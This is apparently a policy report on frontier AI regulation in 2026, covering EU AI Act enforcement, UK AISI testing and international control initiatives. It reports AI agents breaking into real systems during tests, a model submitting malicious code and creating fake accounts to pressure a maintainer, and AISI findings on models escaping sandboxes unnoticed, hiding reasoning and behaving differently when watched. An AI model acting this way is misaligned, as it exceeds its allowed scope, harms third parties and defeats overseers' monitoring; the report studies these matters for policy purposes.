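Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ for pre-training, less than a third of the limit. Yet Kimi K2 was one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out. Training methods also improve each year, so developers get more ability from the same compute, and distillation lets them copy some abilities with a fraction of the original compute. A model can also become more capable after training if it spends longer on each answer or gets better tools. Conversely, a crude model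 from 2023 could exceed the limit but pose little danger by 2026 standards.

The main reason to use training compute as the threshold is that a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can check the calculation. The American threshold comes closer to measuring danger, but outsiders can't check it because it is classified.

Under the Act, the Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes how a panel of outside scientists can prompt such a designation. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Commission an alert, citing criteria such as the model's size, dataset size and number of users. An alert also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate the model. These powers are useful against a small but dangerous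 model if someone notices it in time.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks but doesn't specify how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

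A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it has to examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It defines levels of risk, decides in advance which it will accept, and tests the model against them. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators, but not if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if it can't find anyone qualified.

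The deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

| Serious incident | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as it does under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify that decision to an authority that can demand more evidence and take action if the justification is poor. The public sees less than the authority does, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication helps to address the risks.

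The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

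Meta refused to sign the Code, which is voluntary, but it must still comply with the Act. News reports that Meta had "rejected the EU's AI rules" missed this difference. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way and may face more questions from the AI Office. Signing doesn't prove compliance either. Parliament and the member states stated in the 2026 amendments that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

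### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In the summer of 2025 the Commission resisted calls for a pause, but that November it proposed a partial one in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, where the member states vote, followed on 29 June. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for many of the high-risk rules.

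| Subject | What the Digital Omnibus does |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | Postpones the rules to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU laws regulate | Postpones the rules to 2 August 2028 |
| Sexual images | From 2 December 2026, bans systems that make intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for systems that have adequate safeguards |
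| Marking AI-generated content | Gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training | Requires companies to support AI literacy, but not to guarantee any level of it |
| Machinery | Moves most requirements into the separate law on machines |
| Codes of practice | Removes the Commission's power to approve a code formally; it publishes an assessment instead |
| AI products built on a developer's own model | Gives the AI Office sole supervision of most of them, with detailed powers |
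| Duties on general-purpose models, the compute line and fines for model developers | No change |

The last row matters most for frontier models. The "delay to the AI Act" reported in headlines applied to employers and makers of medical devices, but it did not change the duties OpenAI and Google have as model developers.

The change in supervision also affects the frontier companies. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so the AI Office supervises ChatGPT. If a retailer builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, a national authority usually supervises that chatbot. For the products it supervises, the AI Office can now enter business premises, copy records and question staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company obeys. However, it can only enter premises in the EU, and the largest frontier developers do most of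 their training and research in the United States.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's powers over the models come from the original Act. According to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

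A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information. In the months before August, the EU depended on developers to offer access. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said such access would become mandatory where necessary, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how developers must open a model to evaluators, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine.

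The Commission's most drastic power is to take a model off the market. On 11 September, after a question about OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

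A recall would hurt a company's sales, but it would improve safety less than people might expect, because the developer could keep running the model in America. A model that breaks out of a test there can still attack a server in Europe.

The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Digital Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises it on testing.

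### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler found that the Office had been very cooperative before these requests and now expected companies to have their documents ready.

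The more important requests concern the testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model had got into the systems of three organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. They also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

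The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying that the law "never envisaged the problems we are now seeing". An unnamed Commission official answered that the EU would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could step in once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

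Both readings have some support in the text. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from developing a model, and the research exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But legislators wrote that limit with planned trials in mind, such as trying a product on real customers, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agent on Hugging Face. The Commission's case is probably stronger if the model was a version of one already on sale in Europe, because the developer would already have had Article 55 duties for it. The timing also complicates the case, because the Hugging Face breach happened in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

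If Scannell is right, a company can run its most dangerous experiments outside the Act's scope as long as it has not released the model. The Scientific Panel's experts told Virkkunen that leading companies were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

By early December the Commission had not fined any developer under these rules or opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

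Four months without a fine is not unusual for the EU. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case against X within months of that law's rules taking effect in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts that the Commission has also used the law against an AI product, opening an investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualised images from its Grok tool. At the pace of those early cases, a decision on the 2026 incidents could concern models that nobody uses any more, although the precedent would still matter. US pressure on the EU over its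 digital laws may slow enforcement further.

### Von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) reported that she also wanted countries to work together on testing frontier models. She promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

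The phrase came from the American debate over Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Nvidia's Huang and Meta's Zuckerberg opposed. Zuckerberg argued that each company can slow its own training when safety requires it, and that the threat of liability gives it good reason to do so.

The head of the institution with the strongest AI law in the West offered to "support" voluntary efforts, and the AI Act gives her little choice. The Act can require a developer to assess a model and fix what is wrong with it, but it has no rule on how fast a company may move from one model to the next, or on using a model to help build its successor. A binding rule of that kind would need a new law, and the AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption.

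The EU's main activity that autumn was scrutiny. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel about loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Five days later Virkkunen said in Dublin that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". By then the Commission's AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. The questioning puts the Commission in an awkward position, because companies may be less frank in talks about slowing down if the authority they are talking to is also deciding whether to fine them.

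### Where member states differ

The member states disagreed while the Act was being negotiated. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of the large models behind products like ChatGPT regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Parliament wanted binding duties, and Spain, which was leading the Council's negotiations, brokered the agreement that December. This compromise produced the Act's two levels of duty, with light rules for most models and heavier ones for a few, nearly all of them American.

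Later arguments were about timing and burden. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing in June 2025 and asked for a pause. The Digital Omnibus's treatment of machinery suits Germany and Italy, the EU's largest machine builders. Finland wanted to regulate frontier models more strictly than the Act does, and joined Norway in launching the Call for Control five days after von der Leyen's speech.

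National governments also differ in how ready they are to enforce the rules. The Commission warned in August that enforcement would depend on member states naming their authorities properly and funding them. A retailer's chatbot could therefore be supervised more closely in one country than in another. These differences matter less for frontier models, because only the Commission enforces the rules for them, so no member state can offer a developer weaker enforcement to attract its investment. A government that wants lighter rules for frontier models has to persuade the Commission to propose them, then win the support of the European Parliament and enough other governments.

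## The United Kingdom: government testing without a frontier AI law

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models. It relies on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Developers cooperate voluntarily. The Labour Party promised binding rules for these developers in its 2024 manifesto, but no bill has followed. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a law could cut Britain off from the most advanced models.

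### The case for testing by consent

A research body that can't fine companies has a better chance of hearing about problems early than a regulator that can. The regulator can demand documents, but a company that might be fined will have its lawyers check every answer. A research body can get access to a model before release, ask the developer to switch off the safeguards, and discuss weaknesses with the engineers who can fix them. It can also start sooner. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, while the European Commission could not demand access to a model until August 2026.

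Some evidence suggests that this cooperation makes models safer. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. AISI works with companies on these safeguards, but the companies might have strengthened them anyway.

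Testing without a frontier AI law also suits a country with little power over AI developers. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. AISI's public report on trends in frontier AI makes no policy recommendations, so its findings are equally usable by an American administration that dislikes regulation and a European Commission that enforces it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the domestic reason for government testing in a statement to Parliament: "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to judge the risks (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

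But AISI relies on companies to give it their models. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Only American organisations had access at first, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to collaborate closely with Anthropic.

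The gap ended within about two months, when AISI had a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. A British law might not have prevented it. If the US government restricts who can have a model, as it did with an earlier Mythos model that summer, a developer can't obey both governments. A law would help more when a company simply prefers not to submit its model.

### From the Safety Institute to the Security Institute

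The institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. That June, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give it early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit, where a larger group of companies agreed that governments should be able to test models before release.

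The companies were slow to give the institute their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not done so. By the end of that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had given it a model before release.

AISI's expertise was part of the attraction. An early AISI recruitment page advertised more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and "priority access to top models". By October 2026 Narayan counted more than 100 technical specialists, far more than the number who evaluate models at the EU's AI Office. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

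On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The new name was probably more welcome in Washington, where the Trump administration had portrayed "AI safety" as holding back American companies. The institute continued to work on loss of control, the subject of some of its most important research since.

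The government also signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the day it renamed AISI and another with OpenAI in July 2025, then announced a partnership with Google DeepMind that December. The OpenAI memorandum provides for closer sharing of technical information with AISI, but it is voluntary and not legally binding. If OpenAI stopped sharing, the government could complain or buy from other companies, but it could not sue.

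### Models that are harder to monitor

An AI agent may take thousands of steps on a task, far more than a person can check, so developers often use a second model as a monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions, and usually also its written reasoning, and is meant to stop the agent before it causes harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

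On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests of models before release. They found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

In one test, the researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down any working, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. A monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning would miss any planning the agent can do without writing it down. The researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this, but struggled to keep it up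 over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions, the result doesn't show how often they would hide something in ordinary use.

In another test, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs where the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so monitoring still worked where the sandbox was stronger.

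AISI also tested a newer model, codenamed Derwent, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI did not reveal whose model it was. It depends on companies for access to their models, so it has to keep some of their secrets, even when the public might want to know them.

Alignment tests are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In such tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in one in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This doesn't prove that the suspicion made it behave better. But AISI also found that models sometimes act differently when monitored, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. How much weaker depends partly on how often the model also suspects a test in real use. If it nearly always does, it can't easily limit its bad behaviour to real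 use.

### The hacking test that AISI expected to last

AISI measures models' hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI designed it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that the NCSC recommends to companies and, unlike the earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted weaknesses.

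Constantin (2026) gave the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

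The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards on the public version were off, and a setup mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 explained in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Even so, a sixfold difference in price or speed would hardly matter to a criminal group if the method worked at $168 a time. The NCSC warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" (NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*).

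Testing with the company's consent worked well here. OpenAI gave the British government a model with its safeguards removed, and Britain's cyber agency could tell companies to prepare. But AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within days, and the public results came out on 1 December. AISI had no power to delay the launch, whatever its testers found.

### An incident in AISI's own tests

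AISI's testing has itself caused problems. In July 2026 it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards were off and the model had internet access, which was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

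AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm had resulted. It published an incident report on 4 August and has since improved its sandboxes and monitoring. Its openness compares well with that of most companies, but the case weakens the claim that government testers can be assumed to be safe. If Parliament makes developers report such incidents, it would make sense to apply the same duty to AISI.

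### The AI bill that has not arrived

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for each session of Parliament, said the government would seek to establish suitable legislation but included no AI bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would come the next year, and that it would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body independent of ministers.

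In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill, which would also cover copyright, for the next session of Parliament. That session opened in 2026, and the bill has still not appeared. The original proposal would have affected only a few companies. Adding copyright made the bill harder to pass because artists and AI companies disagree bitterly about training data.

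The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In September the government conceded that its current rules might not be enough for more capable AI (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, though bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. In October Breese wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and even which risks they should address.

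Ministers then tried a narrower route. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Secondary legislation will set out the details after a consultation with industry (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, Britain could gain a legal right to test some models without ever passing the AI bill, though that right would be harder to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Britain.

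A cross-party committee of MPs wants much more, including legislation that gives developers a duty to prevent harm. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in British AI safety policy. They include the lack of a legal right of access to models, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and any power to halt a deployment. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It also argued that people and businesses won't adopt AI they don't trust.

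Reynolds rejected this approach less than three weeks later. He said that independent testing before release should not be a legal requirement and that no single country could pass such a law. He told the BBC that legislating would backfire if Britain then "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access. Days before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

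One fear is that British customers would lose access to the models. Europe's experience gives this limited support. Meta withheld some models from the EU in 2024, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still do business there under a binding law. But Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it. The fear that AISI would lose early access to models is harder to dismiss, because that access is voluntary and companies tend to be less willing to help a body that can punish them. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving enforcement to a separate regulator, though developers might still worry about what AISI passed on to it.

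Neither fear is a good reason to reject all ten of the committee's concerns. Developers already have to report serious incidents in California and the EU, and it seems very unlikely that one would leave Britain because it had to report them there too. A power to halt a deployment is much more likely to provoke the reaction Reynolds described.

### Britain's choices abroad

Britain has been selective about joint statements. It was not among the countries behind the Call for Control when Norway and Finland launched it on 21 September 2026, but it joined the Paris Call on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the Dutch government's copy of the text, lists the United Kingdom among nine states whose leaders signed that day. The Paris Call supports independent evaluation and cooperation between testing bodies, which suits Britain because its main asset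 is its own testing body, AISI. AISI had already agreed to work more closely with its Australian counterpart in May and with Germany in June.

Signing also committed Britain to a clear regulatory framework while its ministers could not agree on one at home. The declaration is political, so Reynolds broke no legal obligation when he ruled out compulsory testing four weeks later, but other signatories could reasonably ask what Britain had meant by signing.

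The United Kingdom holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies. It plans to bring international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), and the Commons committee is collecting evidence on the more ambitious goal of a global convention on AI safety and security that year. Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would partly answer Reynolds's objection that one country can't act alone. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block or weaken the text.

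## Canada, France, the Nordic countries and others: shared international controls

Reynolds argues that no single country can regulate frontier AI. A group of governments agrees but draws a different conclusion: they want many countries to set controls together. Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control in September 2026, and France hosted the Paris Call seven weeks later. Both are political declarations. The only binding treaty in the field, the Council of Europe's convention, is older and has a different purpose.

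### Why countries without leading developers want a say

A model developed in San Francisco can harm people anywhere. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Australia can regulate Australian companies, but OpenAI decides in California how to test its agents.

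Most countries are in Australia's position. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a joint appeal could change, he conceded that the question was fair but saw no other solution when a few companies in a few countries lead the research (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, similarly argued in November that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, 2026, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*).

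These governments also doubt that waiting for Washington would help. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that his country would have no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, adding, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Even if a later administration passed a strict law, it would write it for Americans. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. If those two governments settle more between themselves, other countries will have to accept terms they did not negotiate.

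All this is a good argument for giving these countries a say, but it doesn't give them the power to get one. They also don't all want the same thing. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, saw three options: compete, cooperate or slow development down. He preferred cooperation. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, wanted development to go no faster than people can control. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that France intended to compete to build frontier models, and that every region should have its own computing power, language models and "the capacity to audit these models".

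### The Call for Control, clause by clause

Støre and Stubb published the Call on 21 September, the day before the General Assembly's main debate opened. The launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova
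- **Asia and the Middle East:** Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Elsewhere:** Canada, Australia, Kenya and South Africa.

Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives the number as 21, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Sweden was the only Nordic country missing. Among the larger powers, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to take part at launch.

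France's absence drew the most comment in Europe, although Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* pointed out that not signing the statement didn't mean opposing it. Other leaders could still sign, and later reports list France among the supporters. The Paris Call, which Macron hosted, also credits the Call for Control with laying the groundwork.

The signatories want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. This is stronger than British policy and than the American arrangement, where testing is voluntary. But the request is addressed to companies, and only a law can make testing mandatory for all of them. The signatories did not promise to pass one, and they did not say what should happen to a model that fails.

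This demand also does not match the events that prompted it. The leaders cite AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems. OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Requiring more tests before release would not have stopped them, and badly contained tests could cause more such incidents. Rules on how securely a company must run its tests would have been more relevant.

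Governments and regional organisations are to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. The signatories could do most of this without the United States.

If an American developer's agent broke into the network of a Kenyan port, the developer might have to tell California within 15 days and the EU's AI Office sooner. Neither rule requires anyone to tell the Kenyan government, which signed the Call and would have to repair the port. Shared reporting would close that gap using information that some authorities already receive. It would still take negotiation, because the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality agreement.

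The boldest proposal is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", which does not commit them to creating one. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Verification would be the hardest job for an international AI inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to weigh nuclear material and seal containers, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in hours. AI inspectors would therefore have to check things that are harder to hide, such as a data centre's chips and electricity use, or test the models themselves. For either approach, they would need access to sites in the United States and China.

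The Call doesn't supply any thresholds, though ministers agreed in Seoul in 2024 to work on shared ones. Even with an agreed list, somebody would have to notice that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold, and only the developer and perhaps the US government, whose own threshold is classified, would be in a position to know. The power to convene states is also modest. A meeting could usefully get governments to repair vulnerable software before a dangerous model spreads, but it could not stop the developer. In the English text, the institution convenes states to discuss what to do when models cross the limits. A summary from the Norwegian news agency NTB, carried by NRK, instead described it as summoning states that cross the limits.

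### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and used it to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. AI had by then become a normal subject at the UN. In the General Assembly, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, while only five had four years earlier. But according to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council had never held a meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable models, including loss of control.

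The UN Security Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged on its agenda. France argued that AI makes it easier to gain expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, which can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes.

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first about the summer's incidents. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had taken actions that "would be crimes if committed by a human", and that companies that admitted catastrophic risks offered "no convincing technical solutions". He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report one, and international agreements on AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs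 on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing goes well beyond the Call for Control because a licensing authority can refuse to grant a license.

Two developers then also asked for international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align and monitor them. He proposed common standards for measuring capabilities, rapid incident reports, and secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding systems that let states verify what a model can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

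Amodei's first idea is probably the easiest for governments to accept, because nearly all of them have already renounced biological weapons under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. But that treaty has no inspectors, and an AI treaty without verification would have the same weakness.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted what the companies said. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he told the UN Security Council, and he promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, disagreed, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology, an offer consistent with the US-led coalition under discussion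 at the G7's Evian summit. China took the opposite position to Washington on global governance.

The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote. Its resolutions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, so the Council can't impose controls that either opposes. The heads of two leading American developers had publicly asked for international standards, and the opposition came from their government. The meeting therefore weakened the claim that such standards would be forced on an unwilling industry.

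### Carney's technology stability board

Before the UN meetings, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

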